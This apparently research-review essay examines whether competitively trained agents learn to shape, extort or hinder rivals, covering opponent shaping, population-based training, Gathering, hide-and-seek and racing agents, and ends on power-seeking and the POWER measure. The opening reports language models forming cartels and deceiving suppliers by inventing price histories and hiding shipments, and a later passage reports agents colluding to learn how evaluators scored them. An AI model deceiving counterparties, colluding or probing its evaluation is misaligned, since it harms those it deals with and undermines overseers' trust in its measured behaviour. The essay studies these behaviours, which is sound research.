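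The samples are also small. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten. The Arena results also don't show that collusion increases earnings. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its round and came last, and the September models earned more without agreements than the July models did with them, though different models are hard to compare.

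Deception was more persistent than collusion. All three models in the September round deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Cheating a supplier raises a model's own balance whether or not it has a rival. To measure how much competition adds to this deception, one would have to run the same models with and without the threat that only the most profitable will survive.

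Language models have also fixed prices in a quite different market, the auctions described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, all language models, who could exchange messages over eight rounds. Every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices. Hughes and colleagues' agents, by contrast, started with no knowledge of bargaining and needed enforceable contracts before they could form an alliance. When a market rewards collusion, language models can propose a cartel in their first message, probably because their training data includes human writing about cartels.

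## Can an agent influence how its rivals learn or which of them survive?

Agents in a league constantly affect one another's learning, because each learns from the games it plays. For example, when a main exploiter beats the main agents, they learn to defend against its attack. But an agent can have this influence without being rewarded for it.

### What self-play leaves out

Suppose an agent can choose between two openings against a rival that is also learning. With opening A, the agent wins 60 per cent of the first 100 games, but the rival learns a defence that works against both openings, and the agent then wins only 40 per cent of the next 900. With opening B, the rival learns nothing and the agent wins 55 per cent throughout. Over 1,000 games, the agent wins 420 with A and 550 with B.

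Self-play would still favour A. During the first 100 games, A earns an average reward of +0.2 and B earns +0.1, so the learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to play A. Once the rival has learned its defence, both openings win 40 per cent of games, and the results don't link the losses to the agent's earlier choice.

The update rule shows why. Let θ_1 and θ_2 be the two agents' parameters (the numbers that define their networks) and let V_1(θ_1, θ_2) be agent 1's expected reward. An ordinary learner changes its parameters by

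θ_1 ← θ_1 + δ ∇_{θ_1} V_1(θ_1, θ_2),

where δ is the size of the step. The gradient ∇_{θ_1} V_1 measures how agent 1's reward would change if its own parameters changed and the rival's stayed the same. As Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, this treats the rival as a static part of the environment. The rule also ignores any effect on matchmaking or on which agents remain in the league.

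### Can selection reward what the update ignores?

PBT, which copies strong agents over weak ones, compares agents after they have acted for some time. By then, an agent's behaviour may have changed its environment in ways that affect its score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether PBT can therefore reward this influence, which the learning algorithm ignores.

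Their toy environment is a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should teach the agent to defect. In this test, they want the agent to defect, because cooperation would mean that it had learned to influence its own future.

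Without PBT, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues added PBT to populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. PBT measured fitness by the reward on the last step before each comparison. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the agents often cooperated, although neither the reward nor the learning algorithm within each agent had changed.

PBT had this effect even when it compared agents after every step, so looking further ahead was not the only cause. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose five agents are all cooperating when agent 1 starts defecting. After each step, PBT copies the best agent over the worst, and the agents do no other learning.

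| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | What PBT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 2 over agent 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1 (no change) |
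| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

Defection spreads to one other agent and then dies out. A defector does well for one step, but its defection lowers its next reward, so it falls behind the cooperators. PBT favours cooperators without any planning, because an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago.

Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the possible causes. In the first, they replaced PBT with an outer learning algorithm that maximised total reward over a set number of steps. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one step. In the second, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, without an outer loop. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly compared a reward of 0 for cooperating twice with −0.5 for defecting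 twice. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs when given a particular starting point, and always learned to defect without it.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they rotate through the copies as they train. A learner that cooperates loses 0.5 points and the next learner to arrive in that copy gains 1, so PBT ranks the cooperator below the learner it helped. Swapping reduced cooperation to about the level without PBT, except when there were ten learners and PBT compared them after every step. In that case, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

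Context swapping was less successful in a simulated news service. Twenty recommendation programs learned to predict which articles users would click, and showing an article made users more interested in its topic. PBT improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of people using the service. The extra change appeared only in programs with accuracy above 60 per cent, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the service end up with different users, so the best behaviour in one copy may not be the best in another.

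The remedy could also let learners interfere with one another. Learners that PBT ranks against each other normally cannot affect each other's scores if they train in separate environments. With swapping, a learner could spoil an environment just before a competitor is moved into it. This does no damage in the toy game because defection is the intended behaviour, but elsewhere swapping might reward interference.

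A league already resembles context swapping, because when an agent weakens a rival, the other agents also play that weakened rival. In a population of 30, 28 other agents benefit. If PBT compares an agent with one randomly chosen member of the population, it picks the weakened rival in only one of 29 comparisons on average. Selection should therefore only slightly favor agents that impair a particular rival's learning. The effect could be stronger if one style of play caused every opponent to learn bad habits, or if the population were small.

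The agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiment had no rivals, so the results show that population-based training (PBT) can reward influence over the future, but not that it does so in a league.

### The Quake III population

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used PBT to train 30 agents in the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played capture the flag against one another in teams of two. A team scores by taking the other side's flag back to its own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its own base after a delay. Each game lasted five minutes, and training ran for about 450,000 games.

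The system drew teammates and opponents from the population, favouring agents of similar skill, and calculated Elo ratings from the results, treating a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings. It periodically compared two agents, using their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. The weaker agent then copied the stronger one's network, settings and internal rewards, sometimes changing a copied value by 20 per cent.

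Jaderberg and colleagues give a 70 per cent threshold for this step, but their wording is ambiguous. The most natural reading is that an agent was replaced if the other agent would win at least 70 per cent of games. Because each team's rating counts its agent twice, a gap of about 74 Elo points between the two agents is enough to meet this threshold.

Under population-based training (PBT), beating a rival could also lead to its replacement, but this only added to the reward for winning the match. Eliminating weak rivals had no obvious further benefit, since each was replaced by a copy of a stronger agent that was harder to beat. The copied network did benefit, because there were now two of it. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe PBT's selection as greedy, meaning that it favours whatever is strongest now. This leaves little room for an agent to accept losses in order to shape its rivals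 for later.

### Did the evolved rewards favour hindering opponents?

The agents learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning or losing, because that reward came once every five minutes. So each agent also had an internal reward for 13 types of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or being tagged. PBT adjusted the weights on these events by keeping the weights of the agents that won more.

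During training, the weights shifted towards hindering opponents. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing team's capture both doubled in relative size, while the reward for picking up the flag fell. Agents also spent more time defending their home base towards the end of training.

Jaderberg and colleagues gave tagging an opponent a positive initial reward weight and an opponent's capture a negative one. Population-based training changed weights by 20 per cent, which cannot reverse their sign. It could therefore make hindering opponents more or less important, but it could not introduce the reward for hindering them or turn it into a penalty.

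Tagging is also an ordinary part of winning at capture the flag. The agents succeeded in 80 per cent of their tagging attempts, compared with 48 per cent for human players. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than the humans. None of the 13 events concerned how an opponent learned or whether it survived. The doubled weights are evidence that hindering an opponent helps to win the current match, but not that agents were trying to influence later training.

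### Gaining from a rival's survival

An agent can also benefit when a rival it beats survives. Copying an agent raises the Elo ratings of the agents that beat it, just as adding a second scissors agent raises rock's rating. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) warn that this can mislead PBT when Elo guides selection. PBT itself creates copies, and selection in the Quake III population was guided by Elo.

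In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in about 99 per cent of games. They measure results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 99 per cent chance of winning is then +4.6, a 1 per cent chance is −4.6, and an even match is 0. The table shows what happens when they add a second copy of C:

| Agent | Plain average, one C | Plain average, two Cs | Nash average, two Cs |
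|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 0 |
| C (each copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now seems to be the best agent. Its Elo rating would rise by about 90 points and A's would fall by the same amount. If PBT copied C over some other agent, B's position would improve even though B played no better, so B benefits from C's survival.

Nash averaging removes the effect of copies. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine two players who each choose a mixture of agents to send into a match. They find the mixture at the Nash equilibrium and, if there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average result against that mixture:

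n = A p\*,

where A is the matrix of log-odds and p\* is the mixture. With one C, each agent has a weight of 1/3. With two, the copies share C's weight and get 1/6 each, so B's average is −4.6/3 + 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 = 0.

Nash averaging protects ratings against copies, but it can make B's score depend on games B did not play. Suppose C began losing to A in 99 per cent of games. A would then beat everyone, the mixture would consist only of A, and B's Nash average would drop to −4.6. B's plain average would stay at 0, because none of its own results had changed.

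The mixture can also leave out most of the pool. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Nash averaging gave weight to only three of ten candidates when used to choose evaluation teams. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Nash averaging remains a standard option, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists its resistance to copies as an advantage.

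Agents may also try to influence a score by studying how the scoring works. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents under evaluation had worked together to try to learn how they were scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. The agents were not in league training, so the findings are not evidence that selection among rivals produces such behaviour.

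### Training an agent to shape its rivals

Opponent shaping puts the missing effect into the agent's objective. In their method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), Foerster and colleagues have an agent predict its rival's next update and maximise its own reward against the updated rival:

V_1(θ_1, θ_2 + Δθ_2), where Δθ_2 = η ∇_{θ_2} V_2(θ_1, θ_2).

Here V_2 is the rival's reward and η is the size of its learning step. The rival's update depends on how agent 1 plays, so agent 1 can steer that update by changing θ_1.

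Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A player therefore always gains 2 points when its rival cooperates instead of defecting. Suppose also that the rival's next update will leave it cooperating in 38 per cent of rounds if agent 1 plays one way and 45 per cent if it plays another. The difference is worth 0.07 × 2 = 0.14 points a round to agent 1. Agent 1 loses one point each time it cooperates, so it comes out ahead if getting the higher rate takes fewer than 14 extra rounds of cooperation in every 100. An ordinary learner would not cooperate more for this reason, because it counts the lost points but not its effect on the rival's update.

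When this game is repeated, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting and score about −2 each. Two LOLA agents, each influencing how the other learned, both did better by learning tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies its rival's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account of this result, reports that the researchers were surprised to see the strategy appear by itself.

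LOLA's weakness is that it assumes its rival is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and each gets −100 if both go straight. In tests for *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), two LOLA agents averaged −86 each in this game.

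### Learning to extort

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, does not need a model of how the rival learns. It treats a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the rival updates its policy, M-FOS chooses its next policy, and they play again. M-FOS maximises its total reward over 100 of these rounds, so it can accept early losses if they change the rival in a way that earns M-FOS more later.

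The table gives average scores in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ:

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 each | 0 each |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 each | 0 each |
| M-FOS against an ordinary learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | +0.20 and −0.20 |
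| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 and −2.09 | +0.19 and −0.19 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 each | 0 each |

An ordinary learner could guarantee itself at least −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting, but against M-FOS it scored lower. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between outright defection and a strategy close to extortion. The learner improved its policy in small steps, and M-FOS changed its own before the learner could find the best reply.

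Extortion here means playing a strategy that fixes the relation between the two players' scores, so that the extortioner gains, say, three points above −2 for every point above −2 that its victim gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson found such strategies in 2012. The victim still does best by cooperating. At that ratio, its full cooperation earns it about −1.57 a round and the extortioner about −0.71. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and always played the best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and its strategy was close to extortion. They note that a victim could in principle resist by punishing the extortioner until it changed its strategy.

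The harm to the rival is large, but it isn't spite, because M-FOS maximises only its own score. It earns almost 1.5 points a round more than an ordinary learner earns against another ordinary learner. M-FOS also doesn't always exploit its rival. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents first against ordinary learners and then increasingly against each other, the agents ended up cooperating.

Matching pennies is closer to a league match because it is zero-sum. An average of +0.20 means that M-FOS won 60 per cent of the time at a game where neither player should have an advantage. It won by leading the learner from one predictable policy to another and anticipating each change. So shaping a rival can be an advantage in a zero-sum game too, as long as the rival keeps learning and hasn't settled into equilibrium play.

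These results also help answer whether selection can favour influence over a rival's learning. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better result for each pairing. One method was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks in a population and makes altered copies of them. It produced shaping without calculating how the rival would learn. Against an ordinary learner, the evolved agent scored −0.75 to the learner's −1.69 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and +0.13 in matching pennies. The table's Prisoner's Dilemma result for M-FOS against LOLA also came from the genetic algorithm. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA were about even in that game.

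The genetic algorithm scored each network on its total reward while the rival learned. A network that led its rival into a mistake also kept the benefit, since no third agent was playing the same rival. AlphaStar's league instead rewarded agents one match at a time, and those agents shared their opponents. Lu and colleagues also made shaping easier in these small games by letting M-FOS see its rival's policy. In their last test, a game about collecting coins, M-FOS saw only what had happened in earlier rounds and still scored 44 to an ordinary learner's −25. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored about 4 each.

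### Newer work on opponent shaping

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study in the security of interacting AI systems, because M-FOS needs no access to a rival's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends opponent shaping to language models, training shapers against opponents with different starting habits. These habits made no difference in matching pennies, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the shaper needed a longer period of cooperation before it could exploit opponents that began by defecting.

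Another recent method, Advantage Alignment, works in games with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment decisions. An action's "advantage" is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average behaviour in the same situation. With two agents, the method replaces agent i's advantage with

A_i\* = A_i + βγ × H_i × A_j,

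where A_j is the action's advantage for the other agent, H_i is a sum of agent i's own past advantages that gives less weight to older ones, and β and γ set the strength of the extra term.

Agent i gets credit for helping the other agent if the past has gone well for agent i (H_i is positive) and for harming the other agent if it has gone badly (H_i is negative). Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action has an advantage of −0.1 for agent i and −1 for the other agent. With H_i at −2, the adjusted advantage is −0.1 + 0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = +0.9, so training makes the action more likely. With H_i at +2, the adjusted advantage is −1.1, so training makes the action less likely.

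This rule therefore rewards an agent for giving up some of its own return to harm another, which ordinary self-play never does in a general-sum game. The harm is a punishment, and the agent can recover what it gave up if the other agent learns to behave differently. A frozen opponent never learns, so the agent cannot recover its loss this way, and the same action would be spite.

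## Do agents learn to hinder rivals when no reward names it?

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. Agents earn points only by collecting apples, at 1 point each, and a picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points when this happens, so an attacker can benefit only from the extra apples it picks while its rival is away.

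Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. In each version, the agents trained for 40 million steps, each learning only from its own score. The researchers measured aggression by how often the agents fired the beam while both were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, the rate nearly always rose.

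In a simplified example, an agent can pick at most two apples every ten steps and needs ten steps to line up with its rival and hit it.

| Apples that grow every 10 steps | Rival stays out for | Extra apples picked | Apples missed while aiming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 steps | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 2 | 5 steps | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 50 steps | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With four apples every ten steps, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so neither gains anything from the other's absence.

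### Why Gathering is better evidence than a match

Because a StarCraft match is zero-sum, trying to win and trying to make the opponent fail produce the same behaviour. In Gathering, the two goals would lead to different behaviour when apples are plentiful, because attacking then wastes time and earns nothing. Leibo and colleagues found that agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. This suggests that agents hindered rivals to get apples, not because they had a spiteful preference. The hindering also was not spite in the behavioural sense, because it raised the attacker's own score.

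The firing rate is a rough measure because it includes misses. Even at the end of training, the agents chose one of their eight actions at random on a tenth of steps. This alone would fire the beam about once every 80 steps, so a low firing rate is not a sign of hostility.

Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive agents from the harsh versions of the game against peaceful agents from the generous ones. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival, and it also did better against an aggressive rival by being aggressive itself. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

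*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) later used Gathering to test a training method meant to produce cooperation. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) used a related game, HarvestPatch, in which a beam removes a player for 50 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty. But a patch of apples stripped bare never grows back, so removing a player can protect the apples by leaving fewer players to pick them. The same kind of interference can therefore harm the group in one game and benefit it in another.

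### Do more capable agents hinder more?

In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, but Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase a prey. A wolf that catches the prey alone gets a reward, but if the other wolf is within a set distance, both get a larger one. Increasing the bonus for joint captures, or the distance within which a wolf shared in them, led to more joint captures. The wolves cooperated either by meeting before the hunt or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

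Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, which an agent can do almost without regard to the other player. Hunting as a pair takes coordination that hunting alone does not. A larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was hostile in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack, so greater capability did not favour hindering in general. A payoff matrix would not have shown this, since both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

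Agents that gave more weight to later rewards cooperated less in both games. In Gathering, an attack brings no reward until the agent picks the extra apples. At the default setting, each step of delay cut an apple's value by 1 per cent, so an apple 25 steps away counted for 78 per cent as much as an immediate one. If each step cut the value by 10 per cent, the same apple would count for only 7 per cent, and the agent would have little reason to attack. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive in Gathering, apparently because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

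### Locking away the ramps

Hide-and-seek gave agents less direct ways to hinder one another. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in simulated rooms with movable boxes and two ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying far outside the play area, but they were not directly rewarded or penalized for using boxes or ramps. Either team could lock an object in place, and only that team could unlock it. For the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

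The teams went through six stages:

| Games played so far (approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before the seekers can move |
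| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and move the box to the shelter while standing on it |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

Locking the ramps interfered with the seekers by denying them a tool before they could use it, but it was also the obvious defence. Because the two teams' rewards were exactly opposed, hide-and-seek doesn't show whether the hiders' goal was to stay hidden or to make the seekers fail. It does show that agents rewarded only on who can see whom can learn to control objects that aren't part of the reward.

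The hiders' behaviour also depended on the environment. With one agent on each side and no walls, hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as movable shields. In a simpler setting where agents could not lock ramps, hiders instead kept the ramp from the seekers by dragging it into their room and then blocking the doors with boxes.

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the seekers earned points by collecting food and the hiders lost the same number. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move, then trapped them there with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed with a box, leaving the other two room to get out.

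In the second half of this game, hiders were penalized for being too close to a wall. They learned to trap the seekers with half as much training when this penalty was removed, and twice as much when it applied throughout the game. With the longer penalty, hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers with a box. The penalty changed how they trapped the seekers but did not stop them. It applied to where the hiders stood, and the teams' rewards were still opposed, so trapping the seekers still increased the hiders' reward.

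### Changing who benefits from selection

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested whether different ways of grouping and selecting agents during training made them more cooperative. They used population-based training, as in the Quake III experiment, with 50 agents and five players in each game.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so picking them too quickly leaves none for anyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a water supply, which earns no reward. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to make another lose 50, so the score does include hindering, but as a penalty for the player that does it.

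Agents also received an intrinsic reward, u_i, on top of the points they earned in the game, r_i:

total reward_i = r_i + u_i(f_1, …, f_5),

where f_1 to f_5 summarise how each of the five players has been scoring, or expects to score. A small network calculated u_i, and selection adjusted that network. This meant that an agent could evolve to find other players' success rewarding. It could also evolve a spiteful preference, if the network rewarded it when others did badly.

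The table shows the results when the intrinsic reward used recent scores:

| How players were grouped | Intrinsic reward | Selected for | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | Own score | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| At random | One network per agent | Own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By how cooperative they had been | None | Own score | No better in either game |
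| By how cooperative they had been | One network per agent | Own score | High in both games |
| At random | One network shared by all five | Group's total score | High in both games |

Cooperative agents did well when they played mostly with one another, but only if they also had an intrinsic reward. A shared reward network worked without this sorting. Selection still kept or replaced each agent's policy based on its own score, and only the shared network was selected on the group's score. In Cleanup, the evolved network simply rewarded agents when other players earned rewards. The Harvest network was more complex, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to stop others from picking too much.

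Selecting on the group's score should discourage players from fining one another. In a population of 50, a fine that takes 1 point from the player who imposes it and 50 from the target just meets the condition for spite, raising the first player's lead over the average by about 0.02 points. But it lowers the group's score by 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

In Harvest, agents with a shared network based on recent scores fined one another less than agents with individual networks. Networks based on expected future scores led to more fines, so selection on the group's score was not enough by itself to reduce fining. Wang and colleagues think these networks worked less well because agents first had to learn to predict their own scores. The higher rate of fines among agents with individual networks does not show that they had evolved a spiteful preference. Showing that would require checking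 whether their networks rewarded them for other players' losses.

### Penalising contact in Gran Turismo

In motor racing, a driver may hinder a car behind by blocking it but not by ramming it. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had to teach this distinction to Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for a PlayStation racing game.

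At first, the agent earned reward for its progress around the track. This made it fast, but it could earn a large reward by following a quick opponent without risking a pass. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. The agent could now benefit from slowing an opponent down. Suppose a move costs the agent c metres of progress and its opponent d metres. If w is the weight of the passing reward relative to the progress reward, the agent's reward changes by

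−c + w(d − c).

With w = 1, the move increases the agent's reward if the opponent loses more than twice as much ground as the agent. With no passing reward, a move that slows the agent never increases its reward.

To discourage collisions, Wurman and colleagues first tried penalties that depended on who was to blame. Their attempts to assign blame more accurately produced agents that test drivers and race stewards judged much too aggressive, possibly because the rule didn't penalize contact when it blamed the other car. For the final races, they penalized the agent for any collision, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty for contact that was probably unacceptable.

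When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of these penalties in tests, the agents became notably more aggressive, and the drivers and stewards found them much too unsportsmanlike. Aggression also depended on the training opponents. An agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers was too aggressive. Training against aggressive opponents made an agent less competitive.

Self-play alone was also inadequate. A human might brake slightly early for a corner, and an agent used to racing copies of itself would run into the back of the car. Wurman and colleagues point out that one player's mistake can lead to a penalty for the other in racing, but not in chess or Go. They used a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers as opponents.

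The final agent still learned to block opponents and to disrupt the airflow that helps a following car go faster. In October 2021, four copies of it beat a team of four leading human players by 104 points to 52. In the last of the three races, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The collision penalties therefore reduced rough driving without eliminating it, and still let the agent hinder opponents in ways the rules allow.

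### Safer drones in a league

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained small four-rotor drones to race in groups of four. One agent learned at a time. Its opponents were past versions of itself in 75 per cent of cases and otherwise came from a fixed pool of 20 agents, including some that had trained alone and ignored other drones.

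In simulated races with up to eight copies of the same agent, league-trained agents crashed in 23 per cent of cases on average, and agents trained alone crashed in 78 per cent. The agents trained alone had no information about their opponents, which could explain much of this difference. Agents trained by fictitious self-play are a closer comparison because they could see their opponents, like the league-trained agents. In mixed four-player races, the fictitious self-play agents completed about 80 per cent of the course on average. League-trained agents completed more of it and were faster, averaging 4.96 seconds a lap against 5.06.

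The drones learned to block opponents, and also to give way when passing was unsafe. The reward penalised collisions and flying within 20 centimetres of another drone, although Geles and colleagues describe this as safety learned "without explicit safety constraints". Lowering the penalties for flying close to another drone and for hitting one made the agents faster and more likely to crash. As in Gran Turismo, how much risk the agents took depended partly on the penalty for contact.

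The reward for beating rivals was also small. In a four-drone race, the leader received 0.01 points per step for its position and the last drone 0.0025. At 20 metres per second, the penalty for flying 15 centimetres from another drone was about 0.036 points per step, nearly five times the difference between first place and last. Flying at that speed earned about 0.4 points per step for progress, assuming 50 steps a second as in the real races. The drones therefore had little to gain by hindering a rival unless it also helped them to get round the course. The results do not show that league training would be as safe if winning mattered more. Agents trained alone took first place most often in the mixed races, and Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these agents' higher win rate might outweigh their crashes if only first place counted.

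### Can a different reward remove the motive?

In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) changed a reward partly to discourage interference. Their agents choose how much fuel and battery energy a simulated car uses on each lap and when it stops for new tyres, but they don't steer. Two cars race at a time, and at the circuit in the study, a car close behind another loses time in the disturbed air.

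Fieni and colleagues rejected rewarding agents only for winning because, they write, it makes training unstable and leads to agents "focusing primarily on interfering with one another". Instead, each agent's reward on each lap is its lead in seconds, negative if it is behind, and the winner gets a fixed bonus at the end. They describe the resulting game as non-zero-sum.

That is true, but the agents' interests are still completely opposed. If one car leads by three seconds, its agent receives +3 for the lap and the other receives −3. These lap rewards always cancel out, so unless the race is a tie, the two agents' totals add up to the bonus that one of them gets. An agent therefore gains exactly as much by slowing its rival by a second as by going a second faster itself.

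The new reward gives the agents feedback on every lap, which may have made training more stable, but it still gives them a motive to interfere with their rivals. A reward based only on an agent's own race time would remove that motive, unless slowing the rival also made the agent faster. Fieni and colleagues had used such a reward earlier to train a single car to finish as quickly as possible. They then kept that policy fixed and used the new reward to train only a second network, which adjusts the policy's decisions in response to the rival.

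## Is hindering the opponent in a zero-sum game evidence of power-seeking?

In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that lowers the opponent's payoff raises one's own by the same amount. If raiding its opponent's workers helps an AlphaStar agent win more often, training rewards those wins equally whether the agent cares only about the match or wants power for some wider purpose. Either kind of agent would therefore learn to raid, so the raids are very weak evidence of power-seeking.

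Bayes' rule puts a figure on "very little". It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(raid | seeks power) / P(raid | only wants to win).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent seeks power. Suppose also that 95 per cent of power-seeking agents would raid, as would 90 per cent of agents that only want to win. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing a raid raises the observer's estimate from 10 to 10.5 per cent. An observation 20 times as likely from a power-seeking agent as from one that only wants to win would raise it to 69 per cent.

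Watching more matches barely helps to determine whether an agent seeks power, because an agent that has learned to raid will keep raiding whether or not it does. Imitation could also explain AlphaStar's raids, since its agents were first trained to imitate human players, who raid workers too.

The argument covers only hindrance that helps the agent win. An attack that destroys the opponent's army but makes the attacker more likely to lose the match would need another explanation.

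### What does POWER measure?

To count evidence for power-seeking, one needs a definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives a reward to each state of the world, and they imagine drawing R at random from some distribution D. Their measure, POWER, is the best reward an agent could expect on average over those goals:

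POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

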